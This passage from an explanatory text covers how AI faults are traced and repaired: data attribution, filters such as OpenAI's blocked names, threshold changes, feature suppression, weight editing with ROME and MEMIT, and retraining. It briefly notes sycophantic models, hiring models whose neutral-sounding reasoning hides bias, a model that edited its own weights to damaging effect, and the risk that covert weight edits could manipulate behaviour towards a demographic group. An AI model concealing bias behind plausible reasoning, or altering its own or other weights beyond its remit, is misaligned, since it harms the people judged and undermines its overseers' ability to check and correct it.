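This measure is 0 when both models give in equally often and about 3.1 for the pair that AllenAI used. It accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave in. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so some of this relationship could reflect other differences between large and small models. Either way, the developer can change the outcome by choosing different models to write the answers, but removing individual examples does little. Choosing answers from a pool of 23 models, as AllenAI did for another 125,000 pairs, produced less than half the increase.

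### When gradient size does as well as attribution

A method can fail to find a cause even when it is concentrated rather than diffuse. Nautiyal (2026) tested this for reinforcement learning in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, using a set of tools called BehaviorTrace. This small study by one independent researcher used a single model of 1.5 billion weights and three training runs that differed only in their random seeds.

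Nautiyal taught the model to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". After a short warm-up on ten examples, the model had 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. During the first 200, a random half of its answers could earn a bonus for containing "QZXBT". In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the answers that had earned the bonus reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of random answers had no effect. The answers that earned the bonus were therefore a cause of the behaviour, and a good attribution method should rank them highest.

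Several gradient-based methods appeared to do this fairly well. Nautiyal compared them with a control that ranked answers only by the size of their gradients and ignored "QZXBT" altogether. The table gives the share of top-ranked answers that had earned the bonus:

| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method that looked for the behaviour | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
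| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

The control matched or beat the best method in two of the three runs because of how this kind of reinforcement learning works. The model writes four answers to a prompt, and training compares their rewards. If all four get the same reward, the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. The bonus made the rewards differ, so gradients were larger in steps where some answers had earned it. The attribution methods had mostly found the steps where the model was learning something, and within those steps they did about as well as chance.

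This was partly unavoidable, because all the answers in a step shared one gradient. But when Nautiyal calculated a gradient for each answer separately, the results changed from run to run, and in one case between two batches of answers from the same model. An engineer who did only one run could have concluded either that the method worked or that it didn't.

Searching the high-reward answers for "QZXBT" would have found nearly all the right ones, much as OpenAI found its goblins. Attribution would be more useful for behaviour that no keyword can identify, but this experiment didn't test that. The experiment is also too small to show that gradient methods fail in general. It does show that researchers should compare their results with a ranking by gradient size before claiming to have traced a behaviour with gradients.

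### Which faults have a findable source

A fault is easiest to trace when it comes from a small share of the training examples and those examples resemble it. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model, on a large set of harmless examples with a few harmful ones planted among them. Their method, which compares activations and their gradients, ranked the examples by their connection with the model's harmful answers. Of the top 250, 98.8% were planted, compared with 10% for a standard influence function. Real mistakes are seldom so distinct, but the mislabelled pairs in OLMo 2 were similar enough for a search to find many of them.

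In a benefits agency, the equivalent might be an office that recorded every unfinished inquiry as fraud. An engineer who suspects this can list the files, correct them and retrain the model. But suppose officials across the country were all slightly quicker to check people with foreign surnames. Each decision might look defensible on its own, and no batch of files would stand out. The engineer would have to look for the cause in how the agency selected and labelled its files. To do this, the engineer could train separate models on labels from different sources, such as officials' decisions and the results of random checks, and compare how the models treat the same claimants.

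The best evidence that particular training examples caused a fault is a controlled retraining experiment. The developer retrains the model once without the suspected examples and once without the same number of random ones, then tests both versions on cases that were not used to identify the suspected examples. Because results vary between runs, the developer should repeat the experiment with several random seeds. If the fault decreases only when the suspected examples are removed, they were a cause. If it decreases in neither case, the developer may have suspected the wrong examples, or the cause may be spread across too many examples for the removal to make a difference. The developer can then try changing a whole source of data, a labelling rule or a reward.

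Finding the source doesn't always mean finding an error. The hospital records behind the asthma error, for example, were correct.

Few people outside the developer can trace a model's behaviour to the training data or reward that caused it. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because they knew of no other recent, competitive open model that came with its training data and intermediate versions. An agency that buys a commercial model will usually have to ask the developer to run the tracing experiment.

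## Patches that leave the weights unchanged

The agency still has to decide claims while the developer looks for the cause. It can't correct the training data of a model it bought, but it can change what goes into the model, what happens to the output, or whether anyone uses the system. Some of these patches take effect within minutes, whereas retraining a large model can take weeks. Some are also the best permanent repair, but others only hide a fault that continues to harm people the patch doesn't cover.

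### Where a patch can act

The quickest patch is to suspend the system, if staff can handle its cases by hand. Otherwise, the developer may be able to restore an older version. In March 2026, after complaints about a new Gemini-based search tool in Google Photos, Google announced a switch that would bring back the old search, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026). Restoring an older version helps only if it predates the fault. Every version of the pneumonia models would have had the asthma error, because the error came from the hospital records.

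Other patches act on one stage of the decision process. The agency can correct the source data before they reach the model. After the model produces a score, the agency can move the threshold or add an overriding rule, such as never suspending payments to someone whose payroll records show a current job in the country. An output filter can block particular words or labels. With a language model, the developer can add an instruction to the prompt, or have the software look up a fact, such as the current rules on stays abroad, and add that to the prompt. A developer with access to the activations can also suppress an internal feature each time the model runs.

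The speeds in this table are rough, and they assume that someone has already found the stage that failed.

| Patch | Speed | Reach | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the system | Minutes | Every case | Cases pile up, or staff make other mistakes |
| Restore an older version | Minutes to hours, if the developer kept it | Every case | Old faults return, or the older version has the same fault |
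| Correct source data | Minutes for one record, weeks for a faulty feed | Everyone whose records were wrong | The model may have learned from the same wrong records |
| Move the threshold | Minutes | Cases with scores near the threshold | Fewer errors of one kind, more of the other |
| Add an overriding rule | Hours to days | Cases that meet its conditions | It misses similar cases that nobody thought of |
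| Filter outputs | Hours to days | Every output that matches | It blocks harmless outputs too |
| Add an instruction or a retrieved fact | Minutes to hours | Every prompt that contains it | The model follows it in tests but not in real use |
| Suppress an internal feature | Days to weeks | Every case in which the feature is active | It also removes information that the model needs |

### Moving the threshold

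Take the agency with 100,000 claims again, whose model flags 1,600 of the 2,000 fraudulent claims and 4,900 honest ones. This time, suppose that a stricter threshold halves the wrong flags but also lowers the number of frauds caught to 1,200:

honest claims flagged: 4,900 − 2,450 = 2,450

fraudulent claims missed: 400 + 400 = 800

The agency wrongly flags about six fewer honest people for each additional fraud it misses. That may be worthwhile, especially if a flag stops someone's payments. But two thirds of the remaining flags are still wrong (2,450 out of 3,650), and the model is no better at distinguishing fraud from honest mistakes, because it gives every claim the same score as before.

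A new threshold does not remove a fault in the scores either. Suppose the model wrongly adds 0.08 for a foreign surname. The claimant who scored 0.74 should have scored 0.66, and raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 clears her. Another claimant with a foreign surname scores 0.80 but should have scored 0.72. The agency still flags him, although it would clear someone with the same file but no foreign surname.

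### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

Google released Google Photos, an app that labels pictures automatically, in May 2015. A few months later Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, complained publicly that the app kept classifying photos of him and his friend as "gorillas". Google apologised, as PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) recounts, and removed the label. Yonatan Zunger, a Google engineer quoted by Business2Community, said at the time that the company was working on longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

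Removing the label stopped the insult for every user at once, with little loss, since few people need an app to find gorillas. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported the removal, at least for a while. The fix was still in place in 2023, when the New York Times tested the app on pictures of animals and found that it did not label gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. The Museum of Failure's undated page *Google PHOTOS* says the block has lasted nearly a decade, but it describes no test of its own.

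The block also prevents outsiders from seeing whether the model still confuses Black people with gorillas, so nobody complains. Google may have fixed the confusion years ago and kept the block as a precaution, or it may never have fixed it.

### ChatGPT's blocked names

In 2023, ChatGPT claimed that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been found guilty in a bribery case at a company where he had worked. His lawyers said that he had alerted the authorities and had never been charged, Fortune (2023) reports. He threatened to sue, and OpenAI added a filter for his name, TechSpot reports. ChatGPT also made up a sexual harassment claim against Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. It cited a nonexistent Washington Post article, Turley wrote in a post quoted by 404 Media.

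The filter checked ChatGPT's output before the user saw it and cut off the answer if a blocked name appeared in any context, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. This kept ChatGPT from repeating the false claims about Hood, but also from correctly describing him as a whistleblower or helping anyone else called Brian Hood with a letter that included his name.

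Most people learned of the filter in late 2024, when users noticed that the name "David Mayer" also broke the chatbot. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged this name by mistake, and Deccan Herald reports that ChatGPT could write it again within the week. The names of Hood, Turley and three other men stayed blocked. An article published on 25 April 2025 by the American campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2025) suggests that Turley's name was still blocked.

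The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted that the blocks affected only the consumer apps. Companies that used OpenAI's models through its API, the connection for other software, could still get the names. So the filter sat outside the model, and whatever had led the model to invent a conviction for Hood was probably still there. The filter also did nothing for people who did not know they had been defamed or had not complained. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* describes the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance threats, and they do seem to have served OpenAI's interests.

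### Instructions that work only in simple tests

An instruction to ignore race or sex is harder to check than OpenAI's instruction to Codex not to mention goblins. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés, changed the names to suggest a different race or sex, and asked whether to interview the candidate. They tried four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

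In a simple test the instructions seemed to work, as they had in earlier research. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same instructions, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. Any gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models' written reasoning for these decisions sounded neutral, so an official who read it would not have noticed the bias.

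*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found two prompt-based fixes ineffective. Most of the models it tested rated women as more qualified than men but recommended paying them less. An agency that relies on an instruction therefore has to test it with the full prompt it will use, and retest it whenever that prompt changes.

### Suppressing internal features

Suppressing a feature can work where an instruction fails, because it doesn't depend on the model following directions. In SHIFT (spurious human-interpretable feature trimming), which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, software first finds the SAE features that most affect a classifier's output. A person then works out what each feature represents and judges whether it is relevant to the task. The software sets the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.

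Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on short professional biographies. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using a language model's activations, but every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by recognising gender. They tested it on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The researchers examined 67 features for Pythia-70M, the smaller of two language models, and judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. For Gemma-2-2B, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant.

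The table gives accuracy on the balanced set, for everyone and for whichever of the four groups did worst:

| Classifier | Pythia-70M, all | Pythia-70M, worst group | Gemma-2-2B, all | Gemma-2-2B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then a refitted classifier | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
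| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, measure such a repair by the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

This comes to (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 for Pythia but 0.30 for Gemma. In both models the predictions no longer depended much on gender, but in Gemma switching off the features had also damaged information about profession. The researchers recovered the loss by retraining the classifier on the same biased biographies, with the features still switched off. This changes the small classifier's weights but not the language model's, so the best results come from combining a patch with a little retraining.

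The biographies were an easy test. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the text before training a classifier, without any SAE, gives 93.7% accuracy on an early layer of Pythia and 86.5% on the layer that Marks and colleagues used. SHIFT may therefore have done little more than remove gendered words. Its advantage is that someone reading through the features may discover a misleading signal nobody suspected, whereas deleting words requires knowing which ones to delete.

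Karvonen and colleagues replaced the person with a language model and added a set of Amazon reviews. Removing features again improved biased classifiers, although the language model's judgments agreed only moderately with human labels (0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Other researchers then used a version of this test to compare SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) advises against this because some SAEs scored worse the longer they trained. Among artificial SAEs whose correct features were known, the better ones also tended to score lower when the test removed many features. These results count against using the test to choose an SAE, but they don't show that removing features fails to reduce bias.

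Shan and Mueller (2025) removed features from a larger model, Gemma-2-9B. This reduced stereotypes about race, gender and profession without making the model worse at recognising which group a name suggested. The best way to choose the features depended on the stereotype. Choosing them by their effect on the output worked for stereotypes about professions, while choosing them by correlation worked better for those about education.

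Karvonen and Marks used a gentler method on their hiring models. They averaged the activations for each of two groups and took the difference as a direction, u. They then moved every candidate to the midpoint, m, between the groups along that direction:

new activations = old activations + (m − old activations · u) × u

The midpoint method sets every candidate's value along the direction to the midpoint between the two group averages, so if one group averages 3 and the other averages 1, every candidate ends up at 2. Setting the value to zero instead left some models unable to give a valid answer. With the midpoint method, the gap in interview rates was usually under 1% and always below 2.5%, even though the researchers calculated the directions from artificial examples rather than résumés. The method also reduced bias when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network,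 a clue that deleting names would have missed.

The method had small side effects. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by less than 0.5% for two models and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which an agency that uses a commercial model over the internet doesn't normally have.

### When a patch is enough

If the weights are not at fault, a patch can be the whole repair. Once an agency has corrected a doubled wage record and the code that doubled it, the model needs no change. A written rule is also the right permanent fix where the law has settled the matter. If nobody above a certain income may receive a benefit, the agency should apply that limit directly instead of relying on the model to have learned it. A filter can stay permanently if the forbidden output is easy to recognise and people lose little when the filter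 blocks something by mistake. The gorilla filter meets that standard better than a filter that blocks a person's name.

A patch that covers only the reported cases, as the rule for referring asthmatics would, hides the fault if it is still in the weights. To check for this, the developer can keep running the unpatched model on a sample of cases without acting on the results, and can also test similar cases that the patch doesn't cover. If the unpatched model still goes wrong, the patch has to stay until the developer repairs the weights.

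Each patch should also carry a note, like the one TEIRESIAS attached to Rule 383, that gives the patch's author, the reason for it and the test that must pass before anyone removes it. With such a test, Anthropic's engineers might not have removed their compiler workaround too early.

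## Editing the weights directly

A patch leaves a learned fault in the weights, and retraining a large model takes time and can cause unwanted changes in behaviour. A weight edit is meant to correct the fault at its source without affecting the model's other behaviour. Unlike the pneumonia project's logistic regression, a neural network has no single weight for asthma that an engineer could set to zero, so the engineer has to calculate a small change to a great many weights at once.

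Most of the research concerns facts in language models, such as which city a building is in. Facts have right answers, so edits to them are easy to test. It is less clear whether the same methods can correct a model that too often flags certain claimants as suspicious.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (rank-one model editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual statements, scrambled the subject's name with random noise, and restored the original activations a few at a time (a form of activation patching). Restoring the middle layers' activations at the last token of the name made the right answer much more likely. They inferred that the middle layers look up facts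 about the subject at that token, and that later layers copy the result to the end of the sentence.

Each of these layers contains a matrix of weights, W, that turns one list of activations into another. ROME treats the incoming list as a key, k, and the outgoing list as a value, v:

v = Wk

On this view, the matrix maps the key for the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, to a value that later layers can use to produce "Seattle". To make the model answer "Paris" instead, the engineer needs the tower's key (k*), a value that leads to "Paris" (v*), and a new matrix that maps k* to v*.

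To get the key, the engineer runs the model on the tower's name after 50 short random openings and averages the activations at the last token. To get the value, the engineer searches for outgoing activations that make the model say "Paris" but hardly change how it continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower. The weights stay fixed during this search. A formula then gives the new matrix:

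new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) ÷ [(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*]

The difference v* − Wk* is the gap between the value the engineer wants and the one the layer returns now. The covariance term C equals KKᵀ, where K is a table of keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. C records how strongly those keys point in each direction. The added part is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, called a rank-one matrix. Multiplying the new matrix by k* cancels the bracket and leaves Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which is v*. Many other matrices would also return v* for k*, but this one changes the values of the sampled keys the least, measured by the total squared difference.

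Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 10,000 facts. The model gave the required answer 99.8% of the time after editing, up from 22.2% before. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, but that model answered only 47.2% of paraphrased questions correctly. The researchers also checked unrelated facts after each edit. Because the unedited model answered only 24.2% of these correctly, the check could easily miss damage.

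### How an edit spills over

A layer with two activations can show the side effects. Suppose W and C are both identity matrices, so the layer returns every key unchanged. If the engineer wants the key (1, 0) to return (0, 1), Λ is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
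| (0, 1), at right angles to it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), similar to it | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |

The edited key gets its new value, and the key at right angles to it keeps its old one. But the similar key overlaps with the edited key by 0.8, so its value shifts by 80% of the change, which is (−0.8, 0.8). If another Seattle landmark had a key like the Space Needle's, an edit that moved the Space Needle to Paris would partly move that landmark too.

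The covariance term reduces this spill-over for common keys. Suppose the sample contains ten keys at (0.8, 0.6) for every one at (0, 1). With the resulting C, (0.8, 0.6) receives only 17% of the change and returns about (0.63, 0.77). However, the rare key (0, 1), which the first edit did not change, now returns about (1.04, −0.04). The formula keeps the total disturbance across the sample small, so it protects common keys even when this means changing the output for rare ones more.

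A real layer has thousands of activations, which gives an edit much more room to avoid other keys, but the order of protection is the same. If a developer calculated C from an agency's typical claim files, people with unusual files would have the least protection from a badly aimed edit.

### Editing many facts

MEMIT, a successor to ROME, makes many edits together and spreads them over several layers. AlphaEdit allows only changes that leave the values of a sample of other keys almost untouched. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, describe most methods of this family as ways to choose a change Δ that minimises

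Σ ‖(W + Δ)k − m‖ over the edited keys + λ × Σ ‖(W + Δ)k − m‖ over the keys to preserve

where m is the value that each key should return and λ sets how much the preserved keys count. The developer can therefore trade success on the edited facts against safety for the rest, but only for keys that somebody thought to include.

Other editing methods keep corrections outside the original weights and use them only when a question seems to match. In *REPAIR*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write edits into copies of one layer's matrix. For each input, the software measures how differently a copy and the original would respond, and uses the copy only if the difference exceeds a threshold. After each round of edits, it checks for errors, deletes the copy with the highest error rate and trains a new one on the failed cases. This is closer to a patch than a direct edit, since the original weights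 survive and the developer can switch the copies off.

Such a system can misjudge which questions an edit applies to. In one example Wang and colleagues give from earlier editors of this type, an edit was supposed to teach a model that an athletics competition began in 2006. The model didn't learn this, but then gave 2006 as the release date for the fifth season of a series. Wang and colleagues report that REPAIR handled this case correctly and improved editing accuracy by 10% to 30% across several models.

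### Rewriting a classifier's rule

An engineer who wants to correct decisions usually has to change how a model treats a whole concept, such as a kind of surname or a stay abroad. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, did this for images, using a version of the same rank-one change. Their network often failed to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They took one picture of a police van and replaced the road with snow. They then used the activations for the snow as the key and those for the original road as the value, so that the edited layer would respond to snow as if it were road.

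The edit used a single picture of a police van, but it reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow. Fine-tuning on the same picture didn't help. Santurkar and colleagues also checked for side effects on the 246 standard test images that contained snow. Accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, meaning the model misclassified three more images.

In another test, a model called CLIP labelled household objects as iPods when someone stuck paper reading "iPod" on them. A single edit that made the model treat the word as blank paper corrected every such error. Fine-tuning also corrected many, but it made the model worse in other ways, for example by linking the word "iPod" to whatever object was in the training picture.

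The researchers then generated a large set of similar problems, such as cars with wooden wheels. Editing the weights using three examples from one class often cut errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the same examples usually caused more errors in those classes than it fixed. This is some of the best evidence for weight edits, because the correction applied to cases that the engineer hadn't supplied. The edit still depended on someone choosing the right concept. Treating snow as road helps the model recognise vehicles, but it would be a bad edit if the model also had to recognise something by the snow around it.

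Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, apply the idea to networks that rely on misleading cues, including in pictures of skin lesions. They use pairs of pictures, one with the misleading cue and one without, and edit the network so that it responds to the picture with the cue as it does to the clean one. They argue that this is easier than teaching a network something new, because it already responds correctly to the clean picture. One clean picture was sometimes enough to make the edit. But the best layer to edit varied, so they first had to estimate the effect of editing each layer.

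### Why finding the fault may not tell an engineer where to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best at the layer where a fact is stored. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, had recalled correctly. For each fact, they used Meng and colleagues' tracing method to measure how much each layer contributed to the right answer. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at one of several layers, and scored the edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

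Tracing did not predict which edits would work. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

One reason is that ROME worked almost everywhere. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little for tracing to explain. Many of the facts seemed to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, yet edits in that range still overrode them. Hase and colleagues also tried several variations of the task and found one where tracing results were somewhat related to editing success. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

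This makes sense if an edit can override a fact without removing it. A strong signal for "Paris" at layer 6 may determine the output, whatever later layers still store about Seattle. An engineer who has used patching to find where a fault takes effect should therefore try edits at several layers and compare the results. The finding also suggests that the old behaviour may still be in the model. Liu and colleagues cite research in which carefully written prompts made edited models return to their original answers.

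### Edits that pass simple tests

A successful edit should carry over to other sentences about the same fact but leave unrelated facts unchanged. The table shows some tests of an edit meant to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris.

| Test | Prompt | Result if the edit worked |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "The Space Needle is in the city of" | Paris |
| Generalisation | "Where would you go to see the Space Needle?" | Paris |
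| Locality | A question about another Seattle landmark | The same answer as before |
| Portability | "Which country is the Space Needle in?" | France |
| Negation | "The Space Needle is not in the city of" | Anything but Paris |
| Fact-checking | "The Space Needle is in Paris. True or false?" | True |

Portability covers ripple effects, the other facts that ought to change along with the edited one. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, point out that many studies don't test portability. ROME has no step that would produce these changes. It searches for a value that leads to "Paris", and the search doesn't reward "France". If someone asks for a list of towers in Seattle, the model looks up the key for Seattle, which the engineer never edited. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which edited models often failed questions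 that needed several steps of reasoning.

Liu and colleagues tested nine recent editing methods on negation and fact-checking, using two models with seven to eight billion weights and four datasets. In one example, they changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited models confidently completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but they did the same after "is not". Teaching the model that her language is *not* English had much the same effect as teaching it that her language is English. All nine methods failed the negation test on all four datasets, and all did much worse when the models were asked whether a statement was true or false.

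These methods fail partly because they edit the value at the last token of the subject's name. The model processes text from left to right, so at "Darrieux" it hasn't reached "is" or "is not", and the edited layer returns the same value in both cases. Only later processing could distinguish the two sentences, and the edit does nothing to encourage that. An unedited model may also complete "is not" with the fact it has learned, so the negation test is rather harsh. The fact-checking result is harder to dismiss, because the model only had to recognise a statement it could produce itself.

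The way researchers collect answers can also make edits look better than they are. Many tests use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier words of the answer before it predicts each next word, so one mistake can't lead to another. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested edited models without this help, and according to Liu and colleagues, some, but not all, of the methods did far worse.

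Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop a model from reproducing passages of its training text. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, they used teacher forcing to identify 6,831 passages that the model might have memorised. Only 634 passed when the model was given just the opening words and wrote the rest itself, although this second check also required a closer match.

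Hakimi and colleagues then edited the weights to suppress those 634 passages, making at most five small changes for each. They looked for the passage in 21 outputs from each edited model, produced with different ways of choosing words. It still appeared in 24.45% of cases, compared with 32.02% for REVS, the most similar earlier editing method. They don't claim to have removed the underlying information. For someone in Brian Hood's position, an edit like this would have an advantage over OpenAI's filter, because the chatbot could still write his name. But a false accusation as hard to suppress as these passages could reappear in some of the chatbot's answers.

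### Many edits in a row

A developer who corrects errors as people report them will make hundreds of edits to the same model. Each one disturbs some other keys, and the disturbances add up. Ren and colleagues offer an explanation of why small changes might do so much harm. They look at the directions in which a layer's activations vary. Some vary a great deal from one text to another, while others hardly vary at all. For direction k, they compare the change caused by an edit with the usual size of the signal:

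R(k) = √n × |c(k)| ÷ σ(k)

Here c(k) is the change, n is the number of texts in the sample, and σ(k) ÷ √n is the typical size of the activations along that direction. A change of 0.01 is negligible if the typical size is 10, but if the typical size is 0.001, the change is ten times as large. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model Meta released in 2024, σ was more than 100 million times larger in the strongest direction than in the weakest. After 1,000 successive MEMIT edits, the largest relative changes were in the weak directions. Even a single edit often caused changes larger than the typical size in many of them.

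The formula alone doesn't prove that the model gets worse, because the weak directions might not matter. Ren and colleagues accept this and say that they are measuring fragility, not importance. Their experiments are more persuasive evidence that the model gets worse. They tested edits to simple facts and more complex events, made singly and in long sequences, and checked whether the edited models could still solve mathematics problems. Weight-editing methods consistently damaged the models' general abilities. A simple system that looked up the new information and added it to the prompt outperformed all of them in every condition.

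An agency whose model quotes an outdated limit for stays abroad should therefore use a lookup of this kind. Editing the weights would be riskier, and someone would have to repeat the edit whenever the rules changed. But a lookup can't correct a learned tendency, such as treating people with foreign surnames as suspicious. The developer has to change the weights or intervene in the activations to correct that.

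### A model that edits itself

The strongest evidence that weight edits can improve a model comes from *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a preprint by Fan, He and colleagues dated November 2026. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and to its graded answers on mathematics problems. The model could write programs to change the weights, compare its answers before and after, and inspect its activations. The researchers blocked the usual training methods, so the model had to work out each change itself.

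The model had a visible fault. It often reached a result and then repeated the same sentence until it ran out of space. In one session it compared its activations in finished and unfinished answers, found a direction u that separated them, and weakened that direction by 5% in two matrices of layer 8:

new W = W − 0.05 × uuᵀW

This is another rank-one change. On 490 problems that the model hadn't seen, with eight answers per problem, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. The researchers then ran eight sessions in which the model received the result of one extra test before deciding whether to submit its edit. It withdrew the edit in five sessions. The best of the three edits it submitted, which changed one setting in the same way across many layers, raised accuracy to 63.8%.

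In a separate experiment, the researchers damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with very large random numbers. The copy then solved none of 200 problems. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, compared the largest weight in each matrix with the median. The largest was 1,397 times the median in the damaged matrix and no more than about 162 times in any other. The model capped the extreme weights in that matrix and 19 others, which brought accuracy back to 33.0%. Accuracy on six sets of image problems not used in the repair rose from 7.3% to 70.2%.

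These results are evidence against any claim that changing weights directly must make a model worse. The 490 problems were new to the model, and Fan and colleagues fixed their analysis method before seeing the results. But the edit that raised accuracy to 63.8% mainly helped the model finish its answers, and nobody showed that it corrected a mistaken belief or a biased judgement. The repair was also easier than the phrase "repairs itself" suggests, because a healthy model was working on a damaged copy. The damage also had to be extreme to have any clear effect. With noise less than a third as strong, the copy did about as well as the original on a set of easy problems.

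A learned fault usually has no such sign. Weights that make a model treat foreign surnames as suspicious came from the same training as all the others, so there is no reason to expect them to be unusually large. Even in the easier case of a damaged matrix, the model also changed 19 healthy matrices, which lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points. When the researchers applied only its change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%, close to the original 58.5%. Smaller models did worse, and one with nine billion weights submitted an edit to itself that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

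### From facts to decisions about people

For a simple scoring formula, an engineer can calculate exactly whose scores an edit will change and by how much. In the invented benefit formula, each late form adds 2 points. If the agency decides this is too harsh and lowers the weight to 1, the claimant with three late forms drops from 7 points to 4, and people with no late forms keep their scores. The average score falls from 1 to 0, so the agency should also reconsider its threshold. The other weights may no longer be the best choice, because training fitted them to work alongside the old one.

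The results on facts are much harder to apply to a language model that reads claim files. ROME needs a subject whose key it can edit, and a judgement about a person doesn't always have one. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies editing methods to moral judgements, mostly in GPT-2 XL, and for ROME it uses the last token of the phrase that describes an action. That is reasonable for a short sentence, but in a claim file the model may infer a person's origin from a surname, a birthplace, a bank or the language of a letter, and an edit to one of these leaves the others unchanged.

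A fact edit also has one correct answer. Here, an edit that made the model answer "pay" for everyone with a foreign surname would be wrong, because some of those claims need checking. The surname should make no difference. Removing its effect is closer to the edits that Santurkar and colleagues and Yang and colleagues made to image classifiers. The developer could take real files, copy them with only the surname changed, and edit a layer so that it responds to the foreign surname as it does to the other one. The correct response already exists in the model, which is the condition Yang and colleagues consider favourable.

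The edit could still spill over to other cases. In the training files, foreign surnames and long stays abroad often went together, so their keys may be similar. If the keys overlap by 0.8, as in the two-number example, an edit that removes the model's response to the surname may also remove much of its response to a stay abroad. The agency would then miss people who really had moved away. The edit could also affect groups that nobody considered. Ren and colleagues cite 2024 research in which editing a model amplified its existing biases.

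The evidence supports trying a weight edit on a narrow fault when the developer can describe the misleading cue and produce matching files with and without it. It doesn't support editing the weights again for each new complaint. There is also no good evidence that an edit can make a language model apply a new principle in all the situations where it matters, since models edited with the tested methods often failed to answer true-or-false questions about even a simple fact they had been edited to learn.

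A developer who keeps the old matrix can undo the edit exactly. Undocumented edits are more worrying, because people can also use editing to add new rules. Santurkar and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to manipulate a model's behaviour towards a particular demographic group. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of a ROME edit can help an investigator with access to the weights identify the edited layer and the kind of fact that was altered.

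## Retraining the model

When a fault comes from how an agency labelled thousands of old files, there is no single layer or cue for an engineer to edit, so the developer has to train the model on different data. Retraining can correct faults that nobody could express as a rule, but it also changes decisions that nobody had complained about, including some that were right.

### Three ways to retrain

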